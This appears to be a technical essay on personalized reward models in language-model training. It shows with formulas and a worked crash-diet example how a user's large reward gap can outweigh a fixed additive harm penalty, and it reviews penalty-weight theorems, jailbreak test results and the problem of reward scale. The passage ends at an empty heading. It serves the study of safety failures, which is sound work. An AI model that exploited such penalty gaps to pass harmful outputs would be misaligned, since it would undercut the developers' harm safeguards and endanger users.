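# How strong personal preferences can outweigh an additive harmlessness penalty in personalized reward models

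## Background: a personal reward, a shared harm penalty and their sum

A personalized reward model predicts how much one person will like a response from a language model. It gives each response a number, the personal reward, which developers use to train the language model for that person or to pick among its answers. Some people will like responses that endanger them or somebody else, so a developer may also use a second model, shared by all users, that gives each response a harm score. The developer multiplies the harm score by a fixed weight and subtracts the result, called an additive penalty, from the personal reward to get a total score.

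The harm penalty has the same weight for every user, but personal rewards have no common scale. The same penalty can therefore be large relative to one user's rewards and small relative to another's.

### Learning a reward from choices

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train ChatGPT and most assistants since. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against that reward model.

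The people who supply the preferences usually do not hand out scores. They see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to get from such picks to scores. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of picking response A over response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

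The log-odds that a person picks A over B equal the reward gap, which is A's reward minus B's. The person picks A half the time when the gap is 0, about 73% of the time when it is 1, and more than 99% of the time when it is 5.

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number. They then train it to make the observed choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. The loss falls as the chosen response's reward increases relative to the rejected one's.

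As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a reward has no natural zero. Multiplying every score by a constant greater than 1 keeps the ranking of responses but makes the predicted picks more certain. For example, doubling the scores turns a 73% preference into an 88% one. A user's reward scale is the typical size of that user's reward gaps.

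### Optimizing a language model for the reward

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model that chases the score too hard can end up with responses that score well and serve nobody. Developers therefore hold the model near its starting point, the reference policy. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model seen as a probability distribution over responses.) The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

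E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the responses that π produces. The second is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the reference policy π_ref, where training starts. A larger β keeps π closer to π_ref, even when moving further away would increase the average reward.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert uses in deriving a related training method. The best policy takes the reference probability of each response and multiplies it by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For any two responses this gives

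π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose the reference policy produces B a hundred times as often as A, and A's reward is higher by a gap of 1. Optimization multiplies the ratio of A to B by e^(gap/β). With β = 1, the optimized policy still produces B about 37 times as often as A. With β = 0.1, the factor is e^10, about 22,000, and the optimized policy produces A about 220 times as often as B. Making every reward ten times larger has the same effect as making β ten times smaller.

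Best-of-n selection is the simplest alternative, and it needs no further training of the language model. The language model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Because the candidates all come from the unmodified model, best-of-n can only choose among responses it was already likely to write. The gains also taper off as n grows. Zhang and He (2026) proved in *Test-Time Personalization* that even with a perfect scorer, the expected improvement over a random candidate grows no faster than the square root of ln n. On that curve, going from 5 candidates to 30 increases the improvement by about 45%. With an imperfect scorer, the improvement shrinks in proportion to the correlation between the scores and true quality, and if the correlation is negative, the selected responses get worse as n grows.

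### Making the reward personal

Standard RLHF fits a single reward to everyone's preferences. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while giving each answer as often as people prefer it leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. Only a reward that depends on the user can do better, and researchers have built such rewards in three main ways.

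The most direct design is a separate reward model for each user. Zhang and He trained one LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights attached to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, per user. The training signal was word overlap with the user's own texts rather than paired choices. On scholarly titles, the personal models tracked the overlap score better than a single pooled model did, with an average correlation of 0.37 against 0.24. But on product reviews, a quarter of the users ended up with a model that gave nearly the same score to everything, and selection with the personal models was worse than with the pooled one. The likely cause is a lack of data. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about paired choices, which are so few per person that a separate model overfits them.

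A second design uses one reward model for everybody and gives it a vector that describes the user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains an encoder network to turn a few of the user's paired choices into a probability distribution over possible vectors. The reward model scores a response using a vector drawn from that distribution. Poddar and colleagues train the two networks jointly to predict the user's choices, with a penalty that keeps each user's distribution near a common starting distribution. The model can then adapt to a new user from a few choices, without retraining. On language tasks, their models beat earlier RLHF methods by 10 to 25%. When choices are very sparse, however, the encoder's output may stop depending on the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization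 via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to inferring each user's preferences in isolation.

The third design has attracted much of the recent work. All users share a set of base rewards φ₁, …, φ_K, each of which scores a response on one aspect such as brevity or formality, and each user u has a personal set of weights:

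r_u(x, y) = w_u1 · φ₁(x, y) + … + w_uK · φ_K(x, y)

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn the base rewards from a dataset in which many people judge the same pairs of responses. For a new user, the system then only has to fit the weights, using ordinary logistic regression. It picks each question to reduce uncertainty about the weights as much as possible, and 10 to 20 questions are enough. In a test with real people, the personalized responses won 67% of comparisons against GPT-4o's default responses.

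Each user's few weights can be estimated from few questions, which matters a lot because data on each user are scarce. Lee and colleagues note that users in PRISM, a common research dataset, have 5.7 conversations on average. The shared part, however, needs data from many different people. Barreto and colleagues derived an error bound that tends to zero as the number of raters grows, but stays above a floor if the same raters only judge more examples.

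Versions of the design differ in how they treat the weights. Cai and colleagues learn initial weights that adapt quickly to a new user. Lee and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Shenfeld and colleagues leave them unconstrained but penalize large values. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, use a closely related design that represents each user as a mixture of a few shared prototypes. On a summarization dataset where users differed in whether they preferred long or short summaries, 20 comparisons were enough to make the model as accurate for new users as for existing ones.

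As far as published work shows, little of this has reached the public as of 2026. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) still describes a single pooled reward as the dominant practice. Companies do study personal reward models. Barreto and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, and a team at Alibaba presented a model that writes out a persona and a scoring rubric for each user before it grades a response (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, *P-GenRM*, 2026). But the personalization that ordinary users meet works mostly through stored memories and prompts. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, ChatGPT began saving facts at users' request in April 2024, and in April 2025 a background process began drawing on past chats as well (*OpenAI升级ChatGPT记忆系统*, 2026). In June 2026 OpenAI began to release a new version of the memory system,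 first to paying users in the United States and later to free users (Gangwar, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, 2026).

This kind of memory adds text about the user to the model's input without changing the model's parameters. Gârbacea considers this attractive where storing separate parameters for each user is impractical. It also involves no personal reward from which a harm penalty could be subtracted. For now, the conflict between personal reward and harm penalty is more a problem for people who design reward models than a known fault in a mass product.

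### Subtracting the harm cost

A reward that faithfully predicts one person's choices will also predict that person's taste for harmful responses, if the person has one. Gârbacea, who argues for personalization, draws the line at effects on other people: tone, length and format can follow the user, while content that harms third parties should stay under universal limits whatever the user prefers. A shared harm cost is one way to put such a limit into numbers. Write c(x, y) for the harm cost of a response and λ for the penalty weight. The total score for user u is then

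total_u(x, y) = r_u(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, model people's underlying preferences in the same form. Each person's reward is the sum of a part that varies between people and a part that everyone shares. The shared part is −K for anything unsafe and 0 for everything else, where K is a large constant. They add that K would ideally be infinite, which would rule out unsafe behaviour completely, but a developer who has to put a number in the formula must choose a finite K.

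In the additive form, users cannot change λ, and the harm model's score does not depend on who the user is. A personal reward can still outweigh the penalty, but only by being large. If harmlessness were instead one of the base rewards weighted by each user's preferences, a user could reduce its influence by giving it a low weight.

The sum is convenient for developers because it gives each response a single number, which is all that best-of-n or the KL-regularized objective requires, so the rest of the training code can stay the same. The two models can also come from different teams and different data. Shenfeld and colleagues describe earlier systems that trained separate rewards for properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then optimized a weighted sum. They mention that each reward is easier to learn alone and that the weights give control over the balance.

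The balance also shifts gradually. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives an example from a model trained with explicit weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, though without a reward model. When asked for sexually explicit writing, the version with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refused outright. The version with a weight of 0.5 also declined to write anything explicit, but it offered a romantic scene built on character and atmosphere. Many developers would want this sort of adjustment, which a rule that only allows or forbids cannot provide.

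Safe RLHF instead uses a hard constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the developer as maximizing the reward only among policies whose expected harm stays at or below a limit, which a larger reward does not loosen. However, the limit applies to an average, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet it.

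The effect of an additive penalty depends on how large λ is relative to the personal rewards. Suppose two users' reward models rank all responses identically, but one model's scores are twenty times as large as the other's. Best-of-n on the personal reward alone would give both users the same answers. If harmful responses then lose two points, the penalty will decide almost every comparison between a harmful and a harmless response for the user whose typical reward gap is half a point, but very few for the user whose typical gap is ten points. The second user is at risk of an override, in which the harmful response gets the higher total because its lead in personal reward exceeds its penalty.

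Nothing in how developers build personal rewards rules this situation out. Poddar and colleagues observe that paired choices contain no direct information about the scale of a reward, and that learned scales may vary widely between users. Lin and Brown had a similar difficulty when they combined a reward learned from a crowd with the reward for a new task, because the weight between the two needed careful tuning, especially when their scales were far apart. They had only one pair of rewards to balance, whereas a personalized system has a different pair for every user and a single λ for all of them. If a developer chooses λ by trial on a sample of users, the value will suit the scales in that sample but may be far too small for a new user.

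## When the sum favours the harmful response

A personal preference overrides the harmlessness penalty when the user's reward model scores the harmful response above the alternative by more than the extra penalty that response incurs.

### The override condition

Call the harmful response H and the safe one S. The harmful response gets the higher total score when

r_u(x, H) − λ · c(x, H) > r_u(x, S) − λ · c(x, S)

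Collecting the personal rewards on one side and the harm costs on the other gives the override condition:

r_u(x, H) − r_u(x, S) > λ · (c(x, H) − c(x, S))

The left side is the reward gap. The right side is the penalty weight times the difference in harm cost.

That difference can be smaller than it seems, because safe responses don't always have a harm cost of zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly et al., 2025) describes a harm model that scores responses from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). One response refused to help move people across a border undetected and recommended lawful travel instead. Human reviewers labelled it safe, but the model gave it a harm score of 0.364. A fully harmful answer to the same request would score at most 0.636 more. With λ = 4, a reward gap of about 2.5 would be enough to give the harmful answer the higher total.

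Under best-of-n selection, this condition directly decides which of two candidates wins. A model trained with a KL penalty still produces both responses, with odds that follow from the formula for the best policy once the total score replaces the reward:

π(H) / π(S) = [π_ref(H) / π_ref(S)] · e^((gap − λ · Δc) / β)

Here Δc is the difference in harm cost. If the gap equals the penalty, the exponent is zero and the odds of the harmful response are the same as under the reference policy. Increasing the gap by β multiplies those odds by e, about 2.7.

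### A worked example

Suppose three users ask for a diet plan and the language model can give only two answers. One is a crash diet, which endangers the user's health and has a harm cost of 1. The other is a moderate diet, which has a harm cost of 0. The penalty weight is λ = 4, the KL coefficient is β = 1, and the reference policy recommends the crash diet 1% of the time. All three users prefer the crash diet, with reward gaps of 1, 4 and 12.

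For the user with a gap of 1, the crash diet's total score is 3 points lower than the moderate diet's. Optimization multiplies its odds by e^(−3), about 0.05, so the model recommends it about 0.05% of the time. For the user with a gap of 4, the gap and the penalty cancel, so the model still recommends the crash diet 1% of the time. For the user with a gap of 12, the crash diet scores 8 points higher. Its odds rise by a factor of e^8, about 3,000, and the model recommends it about 97% of the time.

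The table adds two gaps in between and shows how often the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a user with each gap would pick the crash diet.

| Reward gap | User picks the crash diet | Crash diet's lead in total score | Optimized model recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | −3 | 0.05% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0 | 1% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 2 | 7% |
| 8.6 | 99.98% | 4.6 | 50% |
| 12 | 99.999% | 8 | 97% |

The ranking flips at a gap of 4, but the model recommends the crash diet more than half the time only when the gap exceeds 4 + ln 99, about 8.6. In general, the harmful response becomes more likely than the safe one when the gap exceeds λ · Δc + β · ln(π_ref(S) / π_ref(H)). The second term arises because the KL term holds the optimized model near the reference policy, which rarely recommends crash diets, and it does not depend on the harm penalty.

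This extra protection shrinks as β decreases. At β = 0.1, the halfway point falls from 8.6 to about 4.5. A user with a gap of 5 would get the crash diet 2.7% of the time at β = 1, but 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1. A developer who lowers β to strengthen personalization therefore also weakens the protection against harmful responses, even if λ stays the same.

Under best-of-n, the crash diet wins whenever it is among the candidates, whether the gap is 4.1 or 12. At least one crash diet appears about 10% of the time with 10 candidates from the reference policy, and about 26% with 30. For the user with a gap of 1, the crash diet wins only if every candidate is a crash diet.

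The users with gaps of 1 and 12 may rank every response in the same order, if one user's rewards are twelve times the other's. The larger gap may come from a firmer preference or only from the way the developer fitted the reward. Yet even with the same ranking, the user with the gap of 1 gets a crash diet 0.05% of the time, and the user with the gap of 12 gets one 97% of the time.

### How large the penalty weight must be

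To prevent an override for one pair of responses, λ must be larger than the reward gap divided by the difference in harm cost. For the user with a gap of 12, λ must be larger than 12. A λ above 12 is enough for best-of-n, but a sampled model with λ = 12 would still recommend the crash diet 1% of the time, the same rate as the reference policy. Reducing the rate to 0.1% requires a λ of about 14.3.

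A larger λ also magnifies the harm model's mistakes. The refusal with a harm score of 0.364 would lose about 1.5 points at λ = 4 and 5.2 points at λ = 14.3. For a user whose typical reward gap is 1, a mistaken penalty of that size would decide nearly every comparison.

A single λ that works for all users and prompts must exceed the largest possible ratio of reward gap to harm difference. A finite λ can do this only if the rewards are bounded.

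#### A theorem about fixed weights

Pandit and colleagues proved a theorem that starts from such a limit. Their method chooses the policy that maximizes

average reward − λ · max(average harm − d, 0)

where d is the average level of harm that the developer is willing to allow. The penalty applies only to the part of the average harm above d. The theorem assumes that every reward lies between −R_max and R_max. It states that if λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy's average harm is at most d + ε.

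The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy's average harm exceeds d + ε. Its penalty is then more than λ · ε, which is at least R_max. Since its average reward is at most R_max, its total is below zero. The best policy whose average harm is within the limit d has no penalty. The proof assumes this policy's total is at least zero, which would make it better than the supposed best policy.

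The last step does not follow from the assumptions. If rewards can be negative, the best safe policy may have an average reward as low as −R_max. Suppose d = 0 and there are two responses: a safe one with reward −6, and a slightly harmful one with reward 6 and harm 0.15. For ε = 0.1, the theorem requires λ = 60. The penalty on the harmful response is then 9, but its reward is 12 higher, so the best policy always chooses it. The average harm is therefore 0.15, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.1.

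Requiring λ ≥ 2R_max/ε repairs the proof. In the example, λ becomes 120 and the penalty becomes 18, so the safe response scores higher. The factor of two is needed because a reward has no natural zero, so the penalty must outweigh the whole range from the lowest reward to the highest, which can be twice R_max.

The theorem also leaves out the KL term, which Pandit and colleagues add in training. With that term, λ · ε must be larger by β times the divergence of a safe policy from the reference policy. In the diet example this adds only about 0.01, because the reference policy already recommends the moderate diet 99% of the time. If it recommended the crash diet 99% of the time, the term would add about 4.6.

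The corrected bound can be far larger than a particular case requires. If the user with a gap of 12 has rewards between −6 and 6, and average harm may exceed the limit by at most 0.01, the bound is λ ≥ 1,200. Yet any λ above 12 would reverse the ranking of the crash diet and the moderate one. The general bound is much higher because it also has to cover responses with very small harm costs and the largest possible reward gaps.

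#### An average can hide individual harm

The guarantee concerns average harm, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. They explain that enforcing the limit on every response would require a worst-case constraint, which they consider brittle. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) identify what they call "safety compensation", a potential problem with constraints on expected (average) harm.

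With d = 0.05, for example, a system could always give fully harmful responses to one user in twenty, as long as everyone else got harmless ones. If the developer optimizes for all users together, the average reward rises most when the permitted harm goes to users with the largest reward gap per unit of harm, so users with large reward scales would tend to receive the harmful responses.

Pandit and colleagues also give a version for best-of-n that applies to individual responses. It scores each candidate as its reward minus λ times the amount by which its harm cost exceeds d. If at least one candidate has a harm cost of d or less, and λ is large enough, the winner's harm cost is at most d + ε. The proof again assumes that the safe candidate's reward is not negative, so this version needs the factor of two as well.

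In a test with 80 prompts and 10 candidate responses per prompt, a human expert judged 76 of the selected responses safe. The guarantee limits only the harm model's score, so it cannot exclude a harmful response that the model scores as safe.

#### Does a moderate weight suffice?

The training method does not use R_max. Pandit and colleagues write that they use a fixed, moderate λ in practice, and their main experiments used λ = 20. They conclude from tests of different weights that a reasonable λ is enough for high safety.

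The value λ = 20 is too small for the theorem to explain the results. For ε = 0.1, the corrected condition would hold at this value only if all rewards lay between −1 and 1. The training settings clip scores at 50. If rewards could range from −50 to 50, the theorem would guarantee only ε = 5, which is uninformative because the harm cost never exceeds 1.

The evidence for a moderate λ is therefore experimental. Pandit and colleagues varied λ between 3 and 10 during training in one run and fixed it at 30 in another. When λ varied, nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's safety training) moved below the harm threshold of 0.5, but many others stayed above it. When λ was fixed at 30, all responses fell in the safe region, but many had low helpfulness scores because the penalty also suppressed useful answers that were safe but close to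 the threshold. The runs differed in both the size of λ and whether it changed, so comparing them does not separate the two effects.

With λ = 20, the model gave unsafe responses to 14 of 120 new jailbreak prompts, compared with 98 for a model trained with Safe RLHF, which adjusts its penalty weight during training. On JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 such prompts, the counts were 17 and 86. Part of the improvement came from the new harm model. When Pandit and colleagues kept Safe RLHF's harm model and changed only the penalty method, the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench rose from 57% to 67.5%. With their own harm model, the same change raised the share from 71% to 91.5%.

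The published settings also list d as −0.4 or −0.5, although the harm model's scores lie between 0 and 1. If those scores went into training unchanged, the average harm was always above d and the penalty never switched off. In that case the experiments tested a plain additive penalty and show that such a penalty can work well.

Pandit and colleagues show this only for a single reward, however: one helpfulness model for everybody, trained on pooled comparisons with a small penalty on large scores. Because all their prompts shared that model's scale, they could choose λ to suit it. If the same reward were multiplied by twelve, λ = 20 would have the same effect on the ranking as a λ of about 1.7 had before, which is below the range of 3 to 10 in which many jailbreak responses remained unsafe. They list as a limitation that the right λ depends on the task, and with personal rewards it would also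 depend on the user.

Suitable penalty weights can vary widely between systems. *TherapyGym* (2026) trains therapy chatbots with a reward that combines nine ratings of therapeutic skill, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It reports tests with penalty weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. Without a penalty, the rate of safety violations rose from 0.13 to 0.43. Weights of 0.2 and 1 often made the total reward negative early on and destabilized training, so the developers chose 0.1. The weight of 0.2 that was too large here is a hundredth of the weight that worked for Pandit and colleagues.

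*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026), which covers a different area of reinforcement learning, likewise recommends choosing the penalty weight in practice by the scales of the reward and the constraint rather than by the 1/ε that appears in the theory. A developer can measure the scale of one reward before training, but not the scales of future users' rewards.

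### One penalty against many steps

The required penalty grows further when the personal reward accumulates over time. Lin and Brown study agents that act over L steps. Their model of people's preferences adds up a user's reward over all the steps and subtracts K for each unsafe one. They prove that if K is larger than 2L times the largest absolute value of any user's reward for a single step, every user prefers every safe sequence to every unsafe one.

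The reasoning resembles the corrected proof for a single response. At each step, the unsafe sequence can gain at most twice the largest reward over the safe one, so over L steps it can gain at most 2L times the largest reward. But an unsafe sequence might contain only one unsafe step, in which case it incurs the penalty K only once.

For a language model that receives one reward for each complete response, L is 1 and the threshold is twice the largest reward. In a long conversation, personal rewards add up if every reply receives one. Suppose a harmful first reply raises the personal reward for each of the conversation's 20 replies by 1 point, while the harm penalty applies only to the first reply. The reward gap for the whole conversation is then 20, so a penalty of 4 is far too small, though it would easily be enough for any single reply.

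Lin and Brown used K = 10 in their experiments because larger values made it much harder for the agents to explore. In one task, a simulated ball had to roll at a target speed between two walls. The reward was at most 1 per step and the comparisons used segments of 64 steps, so the theorem would require K to exceed 128. Even with K = 10, the reward model learned from these comparisons scored safe sequences higher than unsafe ones. One likely reason is that a ball beyond the wall stays there for many steps and incurs the penalty K at each step. The bound must also cover the worst case, in which a single brief violation brings a large reward.

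The theorem also promises only the right order. Given unlimited data, a single reward model learned from the whole crowd will rank safe sequences above unsafe ones, but the theorem does not say by how much. This becomes a problem when a developer adds the learned reward to another one. Lin and Brown tested the combination

(1 − ω) · task reward + ω · learned reward

where the task reward ignores safety and ω is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. They tried weights from 0.1 to 1.0 on six simulated control tasks. As a yardstick they used the violations of an agent trained only on the task reward, which counts as 1. Averaged over tasks and weights, the combined reward led to violations of 0.35. When one type of user supplied ten times as much data as each of the others, the figure was 0.45. Lin and Brown's own method, which combines learned behaviours rather than rewards, stayed between 0.02 and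 0.04.

Even a mid-range weight did not suit every task. With ω = 0.5, the ball stayed between the walls and earned as much task reward as the reference agent, which had the true safety signal. At the same weight, a simulated running robot with a speed limit earned only 44% of the reference agent's reward and still had violations of 0.11. Lin and Brown had already rescaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 1, because its scale was often much larger than the task reward's.

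They also ran a small language test in which a model chose between two responses about pets, some of which had harmful statements added. Trained on the task reward alone, the model chose a harmful response in 24% of cases. Adding the learned reward with ω = 0.25 reduced this only to 22%. At ω = 0.75 the model avoided harmful responses but did worse at the task. All the preferences in these experiments came from programmed reward functions, so the results are weak evidence of how often real users would cause this problem. They do show that a safety signal that ranks responses correctly can still have almost no effect if its weight is too small.

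### A cost with a ceiling and a reward without one

A weighted sum allows a strong score on one property to make up for a weak score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* with two responses judged on two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response beats a reference answer 90% of the time on both properties. The other beats it 99% of the time on one property but only 45% of the time on the other. The Bradley–Terry rewards for each response add up to about 4.4. If the weaker property is harmlessness, a response that beats the reference on harmlessness only 45% of the time therefore ties with one that does so 90% of the time.

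Both scores in that example are log-odds, which have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds about 2.3 to a reward, and raising it to 99.99% adds another 2.3. Wang and colleagues note that people would see little difference between two responses that beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. But with a KL coefficient of 1, optimization multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about ten.

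A harm cost between 0 and 1 instead levels off as it approaches 1. If the harm model's estimated probability that a response is unsafe rises from 99% to 99.99%, the cost rises by only about 0.01. With λ = 4, that adds about 0.04 points to the penalty.

There are good reasons to use a harm score between 0 and 1. Safe RLHF uses harm scores with no upper limit and learns them partly from comparisons, which raise a safe response's score whenever the alternative is even safer. In a test on 466 safe responses, its harm model labelled 422 unsafe, while the 0–1 classifier of Pandit and colleagues, trained on the same data, mislabelled 22. Removing the upper limit would not guarantee that the penalty outweighs strong preferences anyway, because a user whose rewards are twelve times as large would still need twelve times the penalty weight.

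The classifier learns from binary labels, "safe" or "unsafe", and Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that it does not capture degrees of harm. A crash diet and instructions for a lethal poison can both score close to 1. With λ = 4, the penalty for each is at most 4 points, so either will outrank the safe response if the user's reward model scores it more than 4 points higher.

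## What the size of a personal reward measures

A reward gap reflects how consistently a user picks one response over another. People often choose consistently when they care a lot, but they can be just as consistent about things that matter little to them. The size of the gap also depends on how many answers the developer collects and when they stop training.

### What paired choices determine

A reward has no natural zero, so adding 50 to all of a user's rewards changes no predicted choice. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, because users only compare responses to the same prompt. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a single reward model for all users, and its scores on a benchmark ran from −33.5 to 2.7. A response that scored −15 was about as likely to be chosen as rejected in its pair, so a low score alone did not mark a bad response. Adding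 a constant cannot make a preference outweigh the harmlessness penalty, because the harmful response and the safe one gain the same amount.

Multiplying the rewards by a constant changes the predictions. A user who picks the same side 90% of the time has a reward gap of 2.2. At 99% the gap is 4.6, and at 99.9% it is 6.9. With enough answers, a developer could therefore estimate the scale of the rewards, but only relative to how much the user's answers vary.

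A common derivation of the Bradley–Terry model makes this clearer. Suppose a user values response A at v_A and response B at v_B. Each time the user judges a response, a random error enters, perhaps from haste or a misread sentence, and the user picks whichever response seems better at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with spread s, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ((v_A − v_B) / s)

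The reward gap between two responses is the difference in their value to the user divided by the spread of the user's errors in judging them. Suppose one user values response A 10 points above response B and judges with a spread of 5, while another values it 2 points higher and judges with a spread of 1. Both have a reward gap of 2 and pick A 88% of the time, so paired choices can't distinguish the two users, however many are collected. If the developer subtracts a penalty of 4 from the harmful response's reward, the penalty is equivalent to 20 points of value for the first user and 4 for the second.

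Someone who always picks British spelling over American may hardly mind getting American spelling. Another user may care a great deal that answers about their illness are blunt, but pick the blunter answer only 75% of the time because they misjudge the tone of long responses. Those choices give a reward gap of just 1.1.

Careless clicking has a similar effect. If two users firmly prefer the same harmful response, but one clicks the wrong button 5% of the time and the other 0.5%, their reward gaps are 2.9 and 5.3. A penalty of 4 blocks the harmful response for the careless user but not for the careful one.

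Economists met this problem earlier, when they studied how people choose products or ways to travel. Swait and Louviere (1993) addressed it in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*. The multinomial logit extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. If the fitted coefficients of two groups differ, the groups may have different tastes, or they may have the same tastes but make errors of different sizes. Swait and Louviere test whether multiplying one group's coefficients by a single factor makes them match the other group's closely enough, and they conclude that tastes differ only if no factor does.

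Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010) went further in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* and gave each person their own scale as well as their own tastes. In *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?*, Hess and Rose (2012) argued that choices cannot separate differences in scale from differences in taste, and that such models fit better only because they allow more flexible distributions of coefficients.

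Economists often avoid the problem by reporting ratios. Dividing a commuter's coefficient for travel time by the coefficient for price gives how much the commuter would pay to save an hour, and the spread of the errors cancels out. The spread does not cancel in the total score, because the personal reward comes from the user's choices while the developer sets the penalty weight.

### Why consistent answers set no upper limit

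If a user always picks A over B, the training loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows. The loss is 0.049 at a gap of 3, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, but it never reaches zero, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out how this affects the optimized policy. Optimization multiplies the odds of B against A by e^(−gap/β), where β sets the strength of the pull toward the reference policy. That pull has less effect as preferences become more deterministic. When they are completely deterministic, the gap is infinite and the factor is zero for any β, so the optimized policy never produces B, however common B was before. An additive harm penalty also fails, because subtracting any finite number from an infinite gap leaves it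 infinite.

The user's real preference may not be deterministic. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that wins 80% of the time but wins every time in a small sample. Such a response wins every time in 33% of samples with 5 independent answers, and in 11% of samples with 10.

If a preference is defined as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another, a pooled reward gap can become infinite only if everyone in the data agrees. This limit doesn't apply to personal rewards, because people who disagree have separate rewards. On a question that splits people 51 to 49, the pooled gap is 0.04, but every personal gap would be infinite if each person always answered the same way.

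In practice, the rewards that models learn do not reach infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models end up underfitted, which helps keep the optimized policy near the reference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) loses this protection because it trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. To address this, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues optimize a bounded function of the preference probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the training loss for this method controls only the ratio between the two responses in a pair, so both could still lose probability to a third response that nobody compared.

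Regularization, which adds a penalty for large values to the training loss, also keeps gaps finite. The developer then largely determines their size. Suppose a user always picks the same side in one kind of comparison, and the developer fits the gap g by minimizing

n · (−log σ(g)) + (ρ/2) · g²

where n is the number of answers and ρ the strength of the regularization. The best-fitting gaps are:

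| Regularization ρ | Gap after 10 answers | Gap after 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.01 | 5.2 | 7.2 |

The same ten answers can produce a gap well below a harm penalty of 4 or well above it. If two users are both perfectly consistent, the one who answers more questions also gets a larger gap. Heavy users of a system would therefore tend to have larger reward scales than newcomers.

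Early stopping has a similar effect. If gradient descent adjusts a single gap directly and every answer agrees, the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3. Developers usually stop when predictions on held-out choices get worse. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained their Bradley–Terry models for one pass through the data because further passes drastically raised the loss on held-out pairs. This rule is sensible for predicting choices, but it doesn't account for a harm penalty that the developer will subtract later.

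### Differences in scale between users

Poddar and colleagues found that their model's rewards had vastly different scales for different user vectors. They say these uneven scales make it harder to train one policy for many users and prevent the direct comparisons of rewards between users that could show where people disagree.

Their illustration of the problem, however, shows a shift, comparing rewards of 100 and 50 for two options with rewards of 50 and 0. Both pairs have a gap of 50, so they predict the same choices and would fare the same against a harm penalty. Comparing rewards of 100 and 50 with rewards of 10 and 5 would show a change of scale. The gaps are then 50 and 5, so the first pair makes the preferred option practically certain, while the second gives it a probability of 99.3%.

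The observation by Poddar and colleagues that paired choices carry no information about scale is nearly true when a user always picks the favoured option, because any large enough scale then fits almost perfectly. When the user sometimes picks the other option, the choices do carry information about scale. If this happens once in 20 times, a reward gap near 2.9 fits best and a gap of 50 is ruled out.

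Poddar and colleagues' simulated users probably made few exceptions to their preferences. In the maze task, for example, a user preferred whichever position had the shorter path to that user's goal. When answers follow such a rule, no finite scale fits best, so the learned scales may reflect the course of training more than any difference in taste. Poddar and colleagues give no figures for the spread of scales and did not measure it in real people. They showed that scales can diverge when one network learns many users' rewards, and they replaced the raw rewards with preference probabilities to prevent this.

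### Few answers and unfamiliar responses

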